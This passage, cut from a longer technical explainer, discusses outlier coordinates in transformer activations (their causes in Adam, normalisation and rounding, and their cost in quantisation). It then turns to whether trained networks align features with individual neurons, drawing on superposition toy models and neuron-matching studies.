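The fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight, and the denominator cancels the overall scale. Samples from a Gaussian distribution have a kurtosis of about 3.

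If an activation vector's features all have random directions, its coordinates should also have a kurtosis of about 3. The usual way to pick a random direction is to draw every coordinate from the same Gaussian and then scale the vector to length 1. The activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions, and a sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the activation vector's coordinates should look like Gaussian samples.

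Now take 1,279 coordinates drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, and one coordinate with the value 20. The mean is close enough to zero to ignore. The fourth powers add up to about 1,279·3 + 20⁴ = 163,837, an average of 128. The squares add up to about 1,279 + 20² = 1,679, an average of 1.31. The kurtosis is

128 / 1.31² ≈ 74

A random rotation keeps the vector's length at about 41 but spreads the large value over all the coordinates. The rotated coordinates look like samples from a Gaussian with variance 1.31, with a largest value of about 4 and a kurtosis of about 3.

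A kurtosis far above 3 is evidence that the stored axes differ from random ones. A kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they are alike, because features on the axes could have Gaussian strengths. Elhage and colleagues think this unlikely, since many features seem to be active only rarely. A high kurtosis also doesn't show whether an outlier coordinate represents anything.

### Ruling out the normalisation

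Elhage and colleagues first looked for outliers in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual-stream coordinates, although Dettmers had found that outliers appear consistently only in larger models. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier and ran the model on 131,072 tokens. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates had at least one outlier. The kurtosis was far above 3 on the stored axes, but almost exactly 3 after they randomly rotated the same activations.

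LayerNorm's dependence on the axes isn't necessary for outliers. LayerNorm was the obvious candidate because it is the only step in the forward pass that depends on the axes in exact arithmetic. But a model that used the axis-free normalisation described earlier instead also had outliers, and if anything its tails were heavier. LayerNorm's dependence on the axes could still contribute to outliers in other models.

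### The floating-point hypothesis

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested that rounding causes a few coordinates to stand out. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so a feature of strength 1 would disappear if it shared a coordinate with a feature of strength 256. Training might therefore give strong features their own coordinates, so that weaker features aren't lost to rounding.

Rounding can affect what a network computes. The clearest demonstration is OpenAI's *Nonlinear computation in deep linear networks* (2017), which describes a network with three weight matrices and no activation function. In exact arithmetic, the three matrices would be equivalent to one. But the experiment used TensorFlow, which replaced any result smaller than min with zero, where min is the smallest positive normal number in float32, 2^(−126) or about 10^(−38). This makes the order of operations matter. Adding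 0.4·min and 0.5·min and then dividing by min gives 0, because the sum is below min, whereas dividing first gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9.

This cut-off acts on each stored number separately, so it is an elementwise nonlinearity. The network scaled its activations down to around 10^(−38), where the cut-off takes effect. Ordinary training couldn't exploit the effect because the software computes gradients as if the arithmetic were exact. OpenAI instead used evolution strategies, which estimate a gradient by trying random changes to the weights. The network reached 96.7 per cent test accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, compared with 92 per cent for the same network with ordinary training.

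Rounding can thus make the stored axes matter even in a "linear" network. But the outliers in transformers arise under ordinary training and at values above 6, where this cut-off has no effect. The hypothesis about them involves a different rounding error, in which small numbers are lost next to large ones, so it needed its own test.

Elhage and colleagues took the trained model with axis-free normalisation, rotated all its weight matrices as in the proof of rotation invariance, and measured the loss again. Random rotations raised the loss on average, but the increase was tiny compared with the baseline loss of 3.02 and much smaller than the difference between training runs with different random starting weights.

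A rough calculation shows why the damage is so small. After rotation, the feature of strength 256 contributes about 7 to a typical coordinate, where neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.03 apart. The feature of strength 1 contributes only about 0.03, so rounding often hides it in any single coordinate. But a later layer reads the feature as a dot product over all 1,280 coordinates, and the rounding errors largely cancel because they have no consistent sign. The typical error in that reading is about 0.01, against a strength of 1, so strong and weak features don't need separate axes.

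Rounding might still matter during training, when gradients also vary over many orders of magnitude. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In one, every block multiplied the stream by the same rotation R when reading it, and multiplied its own output by Rᵀ before writing it back, so the axes used to store the stream were unrelated to the axes of the layers' weights. In the other, every read and every write had its own rotation, so no two layers shared axes. Both models can represent the same functions as an ordinary transformer, and after about a billion tokens both had essentially the same loss as the baseline.

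| Model | Kurtosis of the stored stream | Kurtosis on the axes of a layer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Far above 3 | The same, since the axes coincide |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3, much like the ordinary model |
| Independent rotations | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

If rounding in the sum that makes up the stream caused the outliers, the model with the shared rotation should have had them on the axes of the stored stream. They appeared on the axes of the weights instead. With independent rotations, a direction that lies along an axis for one layer's weights is a mixture of axes for all the others. The outliers nearly vanished in that model, which suggests that many layers have to contribute to the same direction to create them. Elhage and colleagues regard this as strong evidence against the floating-point hypothesis, though they say it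 doesn't completely rule the hypothesis out.

### Why Adam depends on the stored axes

The axes of the weights matter to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The simplest optimiser is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to a weight matrix W, and η is the learning rate, it makes the update

W ← W − ηG

Most language models use Adam or a variant of it. In the notation of Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Adam keeps two running averages for every weight:

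M ← β₁M + (1 − β₁)G

V ← β₂V + (1 − β₂)G²

W ← W − η·M̂/(√V̂ + ε)

Here the square in G² and the division are both entry by entry. M̂ and V̂ are M and V with a correction for starting at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √V̂ gives each weight its own step size, so a weight whose gradients are always small can change as fast as one whose gradients are always large.

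Rotating the residual stream by Q rotates SGD's steps in the same way, but this isn't true of Adam, which uses the squared entries of the gradient to scale its steps. The rotation changes the gradient G of a matrix that writes to the stream into QG, and squaring the entries of QG generally gives a different result from squaring the entries of G and then rotating.

Suppose two weights that write to two coordinates of the stream have a gradient of (3, 0.1). On the first step, M̂ is the gradient and √V̂ is its absolute value, so Adam changes both weights by the same amount, in proportion to (1, 1). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient is about (2.05, 2.19). Adam's step is again proportional to (1, 1) on the turned axes, but this is (1.41, 0) on the original axes, so only the first weight changes. SGD would move along (3, 0.1) on the original axes in both cases.

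After ruling out other explanations, Elhage and colleagues suspected the Adam optimiser because it depended on the axes more strongly than any remaining candidate they knew of. They didn't train a model with a different optimiser, and they left open that some other mechanism might be involved.

### Training with other optimisers

Training the same model with both optimisers tests this directly. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained on simple synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed around 0 with SGD plus momentum, which is a running average of gradients like Adam's M. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The difference was large and clear, but the model was several hundred times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and its training data were much less varied than ordinary text.

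Kaul and colleagues compared optimisers by training GPT-2 models on ordinary web text. The models had about 130 million parameters, ten times as many as in the earlier comparison, and all used a single gain in each normalisation and a modified attention softmax. One of the optimisers, RMSProp, keeps Adam's average of squared gradients but not its average of gradients.

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
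|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, which makes SGD impractical for large models. OrthoAdam, the paper's own optimiser, trains about as well as Adam. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix Q, applies Adam's formulas to the result, and multiplies the step by Qᵀ before changing the weights. This keeps Adam's separate step sizes but assigns them to random directions, with a different Q for each set of weights. The outliers disappear under OrthoAdam, which is good evidence that they depend on the alignment between Adam's axes and the stored axes rather than on adaptive step sizes as such.

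But changing the optimiser wasn't enough by itself. OrthoAdam still gave a kurtosis of 381 with ordinary RMSNorm, which has a separate gain for each coordinate, and 188 with LayerNorm. We can merge such gains into the next matrix after training, but during training they are separate weights tied to individual coordinates, so they give training another way to treat coordinates differently.

OrthoAdam also failed with the ordinary softmax, where the kurtosis was 323. In the ordinary softmax, a head's attention weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to read. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, the only one that every later token can attend to. Kaul and colleagues add 1 to the denominator,

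exp(x_i) / (1 + Σ exp(x_j))

so that a head can give little weight to any token. With this change and OrthoAdam together, the kurtosis of a GPT-2 model with 1.4 billion parameters fell from 1,657 to 3.1 at the first token and from 352 to 3.0 at the other tokens, and the perplexity was slightly better.

Kaul and colleagues conclude that outliers and attention to the first token are unrelated problems with separate solutions. Their results for a 130-million-parameter model of the Llama 2 design are hard to reconcile with this, because the new softmax and OrthoAdam each had almost no effect on the kurtosis for tokens after the first unless they were combined. That kurtosis was 170 in the original model, 181 with the new softmax alone, 170 with OrthoAdam alone, and 6.9 with both.

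Muon, a newer optimiser, avoids Adam's dependence on the axes by working on the whole matrix of averaged gradients. If the singular value decomposition of this matrix is UΣVᵀ, Muon replaces the matrix with approximately UVᵀ, which makes the step equally large in every singular direction. Rotating the stream by Q turns U into QU, so the step rotates with the stream, as in SGD.

*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and still about 1,575 with Muon. The Muon model kept two other possible causes of outliers. It had a separate normalisation gain for each coordinate, and it still used Adam for the embeddings, which write directly to the residual stream. The full recipe gives each normalisation a single gain and puts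 a trainable matrix after the embeddings, so that the axes of the embedding weights no longer coincide with those of the stream. A second matrix does the same before the unembedding. This recipe reduced the excess kurtosis to 0.04. Adding only one of these two changes to Muon left it at 67 or 703, depending on the change.

Park and colleagues also trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens, and it remained free of outliers. Training took only about 2 per cent longer than with Adam. They tested this at only one model size.

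Qu and colleagues (2026) pretrained one 561-million-parameter model with Adam and another with Muon, then fine-tuned each with both optimisers. Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it. On the Muon-pretrained model, for example, fine-tuning with Muon reduced perplexity to 0.716 times its earlier value, while fine-tuning with Adam reduced it to 0.739 times. The two optimisers therefore leave lasting differences in the weights, but the study measured perplexity and accuracy, which don't show whether either optimiser causes outliers. Sander, Jalaian and Dasari (2026) reported in *Advancing Model Refinement* that fine-tuning with Muon makes models easier to compress, but they have since published a correction explaining that a software default had replaced both optimisers with the same version of Adam.

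### Why the values become so large

A dependence on the axes could explain why a direction with large activations in the stream lies along a coordinate, but not why the model has such a direction at all. Normalisation seems to be part of the reason it has one.

He, Noci and colleagues, in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, designed a transformer block without the usual normalisation layers. The block scales down what it adds to the residual stream and normalises queries and keys to control the attention scores. They used a version of Adam to train two 7-billion-parameter models on 6 billion tokens each, one ordinary and one with the new block. The losses were about the same. Kurtosis, their measure of outliers, is 1 when all coordinates have the same typical size. It rose above 600 in the ordinary model and never exceeded 10 in the new one. Removing only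 the normalisation layers' gains had not helped in their smaller models. They conclude that extreme outliers result from an interaction between normalisation and optimisers that adapt each weight's step separately.

Normalisation without gains treats all directions alike, so it can't select an axis, but it can make a large value useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) develops this idea and calls it outlier-driven rescaling. In the worked example, normalisation divides by the vector's length, which is about 36 without the outlier and 41 with it. The outlier makes all the other coordinates about 13 per cent smaller at the input of the next block. An outlier of 100 would reduce them to about a third of their size without an outlier. By adjusting one large value, a model could control the strength of all the other coordinates the block receives. In the paper's experiments,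 models given a learned gate that could do this rescaling directly kept their activations small throughout training.

Any direction could serve this purpose, not only an axis. One explanation that fits most of these results is that normalisation makes it useful to have a direction with large activations, and Adam or the gains make that direction more likely to lie along a stored axis.

How Adam produces outlier coordinates is still unclear. Qu et al. study a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. When a linear model has to turn the input (3, 1) into 4, this version arrives at the weights (1, 1), while Muon arrives at (1.2, 0.4). The first solution depends on the axes in which the weights are stored, because it keeps the largest weight as small as possible. But it weights both coordinates equally, which is nearly the opposite of producing an outlier. He et al.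 trace the growth of kurtosis mostly to effects that depend on higher powers of the learning rate, which agrees with their finding that a lower learning rate reduces outliers. They also find that a larger ε, which makes Adam's step sizes more equal, reduces outliers.

It is also unclear whether outlier coordinates carry information about the text. *TWEO* (2026) varies the weights, embeddings and inputs of a small Qwen model and argues that extreme outliers result from training and don't depend on the data. Kaul and colleagues likewise doubt that these coordinates correspond to meaningful features, because they are the same for every input. A value that hardly changes can't carry much information about a particular text, though it could still be useful for rescaling.

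### The cost of an outlier in low precision

Outliers attracted attention because they make models harder to compress. Quantisation stores each number x as a small whole number, which in its simplest form is

q = round(x/s)

where s is the step size. The program later recovers approximately s·q. All numbers that share a scale have the same s, and s must be large enough for the largest of them to fit.

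Suppose that all 1,280 coordinates of the worked example share one scale, and that 4 bits allow whole numbers from −7 to 7. The outlier of 20 requires a step of 20/7 ≈ 2.9. Every value between −1.43 and 1.43 then rounds to zero, including about 85 per cent of the other coordinates. The typical error in the other coordinates is about 0.8, nearly as large as the values themselves. After a random rotation, the largest value is about 4 and the step is about 0.57. Only about a fifth of the coordinates round to zero, and the typical error is about 0.16. Rotating back doesn't increase the total error, because a rotation preserves lengths.

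With 8 bits, an outlier of 20 would do little harm because the step would be only about 0.16, but real outliers can be much larger. In the 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 model that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam, the largest activations averaged about 7,000, excluding the first token. Storing that model's weights and activations in 8 bits with one scale per tensor raised its perplexity from 13.4 to 45.1. The same change raised perplexity only from 13.3 to 13.5 in the model trained with OrthoAdam and the new softmax.

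Engineers can rotate an existing model before quantising it. QuaRot uses random Hadamard rotations, and SpinQuant learns its rotations. Park and colleagues applied both to their models and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text with 4-bit weights and activations.

| Method | Model trained with Adam | Model trained with the full recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| QuaRot | 16.6 | 14.4 |
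| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

Rotation restores the Adam model's performance almost completely. The information was already present, but in coordinates poorly suited to a shared scale. Rotation also helps the model without outliers, which still performs better under every method.

A shared scale does less damage if fewer numbers share it. NVFP4, a recent 4-bit format from the chip maker Nvidia, gives every block of 16 numbers its own scale, so the outlier in the example would spoil 15 other coordinates instead of 1,279. Researchers still study outliers in NVFP4, as in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026). *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* reports that models of 24 billion parameters lost between 1.23 and 2.76 points when converted to a 4-bit format, depending on how the design dealt with outliers. The loss was smallest with the learned gate and largest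 with a design that moved the large values from the activations into learned scale factors.

Newer training methods may not make rotation unnecessary. Qu and colleagues note that developers still pretrain most open models with Adam. Some very large ones, such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, used Muon, but developers usually still train the embeddings with Adam. Park and colleagues' result with Muon alone suggests that such models could still have outliers.

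Rotation makes the numbers easier to store, but the large direction remains in the stream and can mislead an analyst whichever axes are used. Suppose two vectors like the one in the example both have the value 20 at the same coordinate, and their other 1,279 coordinates are unrelated. Their cosine similarity is then about 400/1,679 ≈ 0.24 instead of about 0. With an outlier of 100, it would be about 0.89. Two residual-stream vectors can therefore look very similar because of one coordinate that is large for every text.

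## Do trained networks line up their features with neurons?

The outlier coordinates of the residual stream suggest that training can favour a stored axis without representing anything meaningful along it. The same could be true of MLP activations. Algebra shows that the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes matter to the computation, but finding out whether features lie along them requires studying trained networks. Elhage and colleagues describe two opposing pressures on a feature in an MLP layer. The nonlinearity encourages the feature to align with a neuron, while a shortage of neurons pushes it away from the axes.

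### Why a nonlinearity rewards alignment

Suppose a layer has to compute the absolute value of a feature x. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This works for any values of the other features, because both neurons depend only on x. Now suppose there is a second feature y, and every neuron's input is ±(x + y) or ±(x − y). No weighted sum of such neurons equals |x|, however many there are, because their slopes change only where x = −y or x = y, while the slope of |x| changes where x = 0. If a layer has to apply a nonlinear function to each feature separately, and has enough neurons, the simplest solution is to give each feature its own neurons.

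Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compute the absolute values of three features with six neurons. In the trained network, each feature had one neuron for its positive side and one for its negative side, with arbitrary scale factors.

### Three features in two neurons

The other pressure appears when there are more features than neurons. Take three features, A, B and C, each either absent (0) or present (1), and a layer with only two neurons:

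a_1 = ReLU(A + B − C)

a_2 = ReLU(A − B + C)

The next layer estimates A as ReLU(a_1 + a_2 − 1), B as ReLU(a_1 − a_2) and C as ReLU(a_2 − a_1).

| Features present | Activations | Estimates of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (2, 0) | 1, 2, 0 |
| A and C | (0, 2) | 1, 0, 2 |
| B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
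| All three | (1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 |

The estimates are correct as long as no more than one feature is present. This is superposition, in which features outnumber dimensions and their directions are not all perpendicular. Here the directions are (1, 1) for A, (1, 0) for B and (0, 1) for C. Both neurons are polysemantic, since neuron 1 is active for both A and B, and neuron 2 for both A and C. A feature can therefore align with a neuron that also responds to other features. B lies exactly along the axis of neuron 1, but activity in neuron 1 doesn't show that B is present, because A also activates it.

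The usefulness of this arrangement depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the expected squared error is 4p² − 2p³. Giving A and B a neuron each and always guessing p for C has an expected squared error of p − p². When p is 0.5, the error is 0.75 with superposition and 0.25 with separate neurons. When p is 0.05, the errors are about 0.01 and 0.05, so superposition has about a fifth of the error. The two errors are equal when p is about 0.22.

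A wide layer can hold far more features in superposition than this one, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Since the directions are not exactly perpendicular, each active feature looks like a slight activation of many others. A nonlinearity can filter out much of this interference if few features are active at once.

### What the toy networks learned

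In their main toy model, Elhage and colleagues compressed a list of features x into a shorter vector h and reconstructed it:

h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss weighted some features more heavily than others. With five features and two hidden coordinates, the network stored only the two most important features when all five were usually present. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

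No nonlinearity acts on h in this model, so we can rotate the pentagon to any angle without changing the output. When the researchers added a ReLU to the hidden layer, many neurons came to respond to only one feature each. At each level of sparsity, they then trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and kept the one with the lowest loss.

| How often each feature is present | Arrangement in the best network |
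|---|---|
| 50 per cent or more | Every neuron represents one feature |
| 20 to 50 per cent | The three most important features have their own neurons, and the next three share two neurons |
| 5 to 8 per cent | Eight features share all five neurons |
| 4 per cent or less | Each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons |

The second row shows the code from the worked example. In the last row, the five neurons form ten pairs, one for each feature.

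One weakness of this network as a model of real ones is that its task is only to copy the features, which the hidden ReLU makes harder. When Elhage and colleagues gave the hidden neurons biases, training made the biases positive, which kept the neurons in the range where ReLU leaves its input unchanged. They therefore returned to the task of computing absolute values, which requires the nonlinearity, with 100 features and 40 neurons. When each feature was present at least 30 per cent of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10 per cent a few neurons began to mix features, and at 0.1 per cent all of them were highly polysemantic.

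One of these networks shows how a shared neuron can still be useful. The neuron has the activation ReLU(2x − ½y), and contributes half of this to the estimate of |x| and twice this to the estimate of |y|. If x is 1 and y is 0, the activation is 2, so the neuron contributes the correct value of 1 to |x| but a false value of 4 to |y|. If x is 0 and y is −1, the activation is 0.5, so it contributes the correct value of 1 to |y| and only 0.25 to |x|. Almost all the interference is therefore from x to the estimate of |y|. A second neuron, active when x is positive, subtracts a large amount from that estimate, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

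Many neurons in these networks had one feature with a large weight and others with small weights. The largest activations of such a neuron nearly all come from its main feature, while its smaller activations come from a mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues note that this resembles what researchers have found in language models.

### An activation function designed for alignment

If alignment depends on the nonlinearity, a different nonlinearity might strengthen it. In Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, published in 2022, researchers replaced the activation function in a transformer's MLP blocks with one they called SoLU. A summary on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, gives the formula:

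SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

SoLU multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share, which is much greater for the largest values in the layer. Each share depends on the whole layer, so SoLU isn't strictly elementwise, but it still treats the neuron axes differently from other directions.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (6, 2, 2, 2), the sum of the two | (5.69, 0.03, 0.03, 0.03) |

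The first two inputs have the same length, but the one on a neuron axis keeps about 95 per cent of its strength, while the one spread over four neurons keeps only a quarter. When both are present, the part spread over the other three neurons almost disappears. There is therefore strong pressure during training to put features on single neurons.

In randomised and blinded tests, a significantly larger share of neurons in SoLU models seemed to correspond to easily understood concepts, and the models performed about as well as ordinary ones. But Anthropic also found some evidence that SoLU made certain features clearer by "hiding" others. The table suggests how. SoLU shrinks the vector (2, 2, 2, 2) without removing it, so a later layer with weights four times as large could recover it whenever nothing stronger is present. The researchers suspect that many features essential to the model's performance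 still don't align with neurons. The essay *Interpretability isn't Free* quotes this passage and takes it as a hint that part of the problem can't be solved. A higher share of clear neurons therefore doesn't prove that a network uses less superposition.

### Moving the special axes

A more direct test is to apply the nonlinearity along different axes and see whether the activations line up with them. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) does this with tanh. In the simplest case, tanh is applied along a rotated set of perpendicular axes b_1, b_2 and so on, just as the function R·ReLU(Rᵀx) described earlier applies ReLU along rotated axes.

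To find out where the activations gather, Bird takes two of the special directions, b_1 and b_2, and rotates a pointer through a full circle in the plane that contains them. At each angle he measures the share of activation vectors that lie close to the pointer:

share(θ) = proportion of vectors a for which (a/‖a‖)·p(θ) ≥ 0.9

Here p(θ) is the pointer at angle θ, and a cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of about 26 degrees. If the vectors pointed in random directions in a ten-dimensional space, fewer than one in 10,000 would be this close to the pointer. If they gather around the special axes, the share of vectors this close rises and falls as the pointer turns, with peaks every 90 degrees. Bird repeats the measurement for every pair of special axes.

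The networks were autoencoders, which learn to reproduce an input after compressing it into a short vector. They processed MNIST or CIFAR images, and the layer that Bird measured had only 10 or 24 neurons. He trained them with gradient descent and momentum instead of Adam, and left out normalisation, so that only the activation function would single out any axes. In the main experiments, no activation function came before the measured layer, so any alignment had to come from the learned weights and not from tanh squeezing the values there.

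Before training there was no clear pattern. After training, the share rose and fell in step with the axes of the new activation function. In a network with ten neurons, Bird repeated the measurement on random axes and found no signal. On the stored axes he found only one small peak, which he considered insignificant. This is good causal evidence that the activation function determines where activations gather. In ordinary networks they gather around the stored axes because the programmer applies the function along those axes.

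In some networks, however, the activations gathered midway between the special axes instead of along them. Bird suggests that this could increase capacity. Ten perpendicular axes have 20 directions, counting both signs, but 2^10 = 1,024 directions lie midway between all ten axes. Using those directions would also cause more interference, much as in the toy models.

Activations that gather around an axis don't necessarily represent a separate feature there. In some planes, around 90 per cent of the images lay close to an axis, so direction alone doesn't distinguish them. Bird acknowledges that testing for this would require dividing the images into meaningful groups. He tried this for a few hand-picked axes. In a CIFAR network, one axis was negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses. He interprets it as separating scenes with sky or water from woodland, but calls these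 results preliminary. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model.

### Do separately trained networks find the same axes?

If features tend to align with neurons, two networks trained on the same task from different random weights might end up with similar neurons in a different order. Khosla and Williams (2023) tested this in *Soft Matching Distance* by pairing the neurons of two networks so that their activations on the same images correlate as strongly as possible. If the networks have the same number of neurons, the pairing is one-to-one and the score is the average correlation across pairs. Otherwise, the method divides each neuron's match among several partners.

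They then rotated the axes of one network gradually, from the stored axes to a random set, and computed the score at each stage to see whether it fell. For example, suppose two networks each have one neuron for feature p and one for feature q, where p and q are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The best pairing has an average correlation of 1. If we turn one network's axes by 45 degrees, its coordinates become (p + q)/√2 and (q − p)/√2, and the best average falls to about 0.71. If the two networks' original neurons had no particular relation to each other, rotation would not change the score on average.

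In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the score was highest on the stored axes and fell gradually with rotation, in both early and late layers. The same was true when the two networks had different designs (ResNet20 and VGG16), and when one had learned to sort images into 10 classes and the other into 100. Khosla and Williams conclude that networks converge on similar but not identical axes.

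Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, reach a different conclusion with a similar measure. For two layers of n neurons each, they compute

max over pairings π of Σ Cov(X_i, Y_π(i))

where X_i is the activation of neuron i in one network and Y_π(i) that of its partner in the other. They averaged the result over all layers. In ResNet20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, it stayed well below the value of 1 that would indicate a near-perfect match, even when they made the layers 32 times wider. Two untrained networks also matched better than two trained ones at every width except the narrowest.

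A trained network can still depend on its own axes, even if another network would learn different ones. Brown and colleagues also ran a rotation test like that of Godfrey and colleagues, but rotated one layer after another. The retrained later layers couldn't undo the rotations, and accuracy was about as poor as if the rotated layers had kept random weights.

The disagreement about convergence comes largely from the choice of baseline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two trained networks match with a score of 0.4, which falls to 0.2 when we rotate one of them. Two untrained networks match with a score of 0.5. Khosla and Williams would compare 0.4 with 0.2 and find that the original axes match better than random ones. Brown and colleagues would compare 0.4 with 0.5 and find that training hasn't brought the neurons closer together. Both findings would be correct. Untrained neurons might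 match well because many respond to broad properties of an image, such as its brightness, and training could replace these responses with more specific and varied ones. Applying the rotation test to untrained networks would show how much of Khosla and Williams's effect comes from training.

Part of the variation between networks seems to arise in the first few layers. When Brown and colleagues trained a network whose first two blocks were frozen copies of another network's, the neurons in its later layers matched the other network's much better. This held for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. So the neurons a layer develops depend partly on the axes in which it receives its input.

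Their experiments also weaken a common argument for convergence, that two networks' neurons correspond if averaging the networks' weights works well after reordering, as it did for Theus and colleagues. Brown and colleagues found that averaging becomes less harmful in wider networks even without reordering, and even when one of the two networks has random weights. Wide networks seem to tolerate averaging partly because they are robust to noise, so successful averaging can make their neurons seem more similar than they are.

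### Joining two networks together

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a single extra layer, and trained only that layer. In one version, the extra layer could only reorder and rescale the channels, as a ReLU layer allows, so stitching would not reduce accuracy if the two networks differed only in these ways.

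The results cover 32 pairs of small convolutional networks with about 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Reordering and rescaling the channels reduced accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at all but one of the layers tested. A stitching layer that could mix the channels freely did better, coming close to the original accuracy. Godfrey and colleagues also tried stitching layers that could mix channels but had to compress them into a few dimensions. These had more adjustable parameters than the reordering version but reduced accuracy more.

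Much of the information that one network uses from another is thus available channel by channel, but some of it is spread over several channels. This is consistent with polysemantic neurons and with a direct comparison of activations, in which similarity after reordering and rescaling was 0.62 at the network's third layer and 0.44 at the tenth, where 1 would be a perfect match. Stitching is more lenient than correlation because it tolerates differences in activations that don't affect how the later layers classify the image.

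### Universal neurons in language models

The comparisons above used image networks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2024) looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different random weights. They computed correlations between the neurons' activations over 100 million tokens, and counted a neuron as universal if it consistently matched neurons in the other models much better than it matched randomly rotated versions of their activations. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal.

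A few neuron axes in these models are therefore clearly not arbitrary, but most neurons have no close counterpart in the other models. Those neurons may still be meaningful, since one model could use a single neuron for a feature that another model spreads over several.

### Specialised coordinates without a nonlinearity

In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) report that coordinates can also become specialised where no nonlinearity acts on them. They used the activations of image networks to predict fMRI recordings of a person's brain activity while that person looked at the same pictures. Rotating the activations doesn't affect such a prediction if it can use every coordinate, so they kept only the coordinates with the largest weights, refitted the prediction, and measured how much accuracy remained. If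 a small share of the stored coordinates predicts brain activity better than an equally small share of randomly rotated ones, the useful information is concentrated on the stored axes.

They found this concentration in some vision transformers, at layer outputs that don't pass through an activation function. In some cases the stored coordinates did as well as principal components. Among vision transformers of the same design, those trained to match images with text, or trained without labels, had more specialised coordinates than those trained to classify images.

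Coordinates therefore seem able to specialise without an elementwise nonlinearity. Robinson and Bonner suggest that the cause may be an optimiser that adjusts each weight separately, as with the outlier dimensions of language models. Their evidence comes from one person's brain scans and concerns how concentrated the useful information is. A coordinate that helps predict brain activity could still respond to several unrelated features.

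## Are single neurons easier to understand than other directions?

If features tend to lie along neurons, a single neuron should be easier to interpret than a direction chosen at random. Researchers can test this by rotating a trained layer's axes and checking whether the new coordinates are as easy for people to interpret as the old ones. An early comparison in 2013 found no difference, but a more systematic one in 2017 found a large one.

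### Random directions that looked meaningful

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared neurons with random directions in the upper layers of image networks. For neuron i, they looked for the images x with the largest values of

φ(x)·e_i

where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector. For a random direction v, they looked for the images with the largest values of φ(x)·v. They searched only images that the network hadn't seen during training. One network classified the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the other was AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012.

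In both cases, the top images had something in common. One neuron of the MNIST network responded most strongly to 0s, 5s and 6s, which all have a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded most strongly to 2s with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the standard basis is no better than a random one for inspecting a layer, and that the space as a whole carries the layer's meaning.

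The paper's evidence is a few rows of images, judged by eye. It gives no count of how many neurons or random directions had a clear theme, so it could easily have missed a difference of degree. MNIST also makes themes easy to find because, with only ten digits, the top images for any direction are likely to include several of the same digit.

### Counting the channels that match a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with a score. They combined several image collections into one dataset, Broden, whose labels mark where each of 1,197 concepts appears. The concepts include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. The method scores each channel of a convolutional layer in four steps:

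1. Find the level that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset.
2. Enlarge the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image, and mark every pixel above that level.
3. For each concept, count the pixels that are both marked and labelled with the concept, and divide by the number that are marked, labelled or both. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
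4. Give the channel the concept with the highest IoU, and count it as a detector if the IoU is above 0.04.

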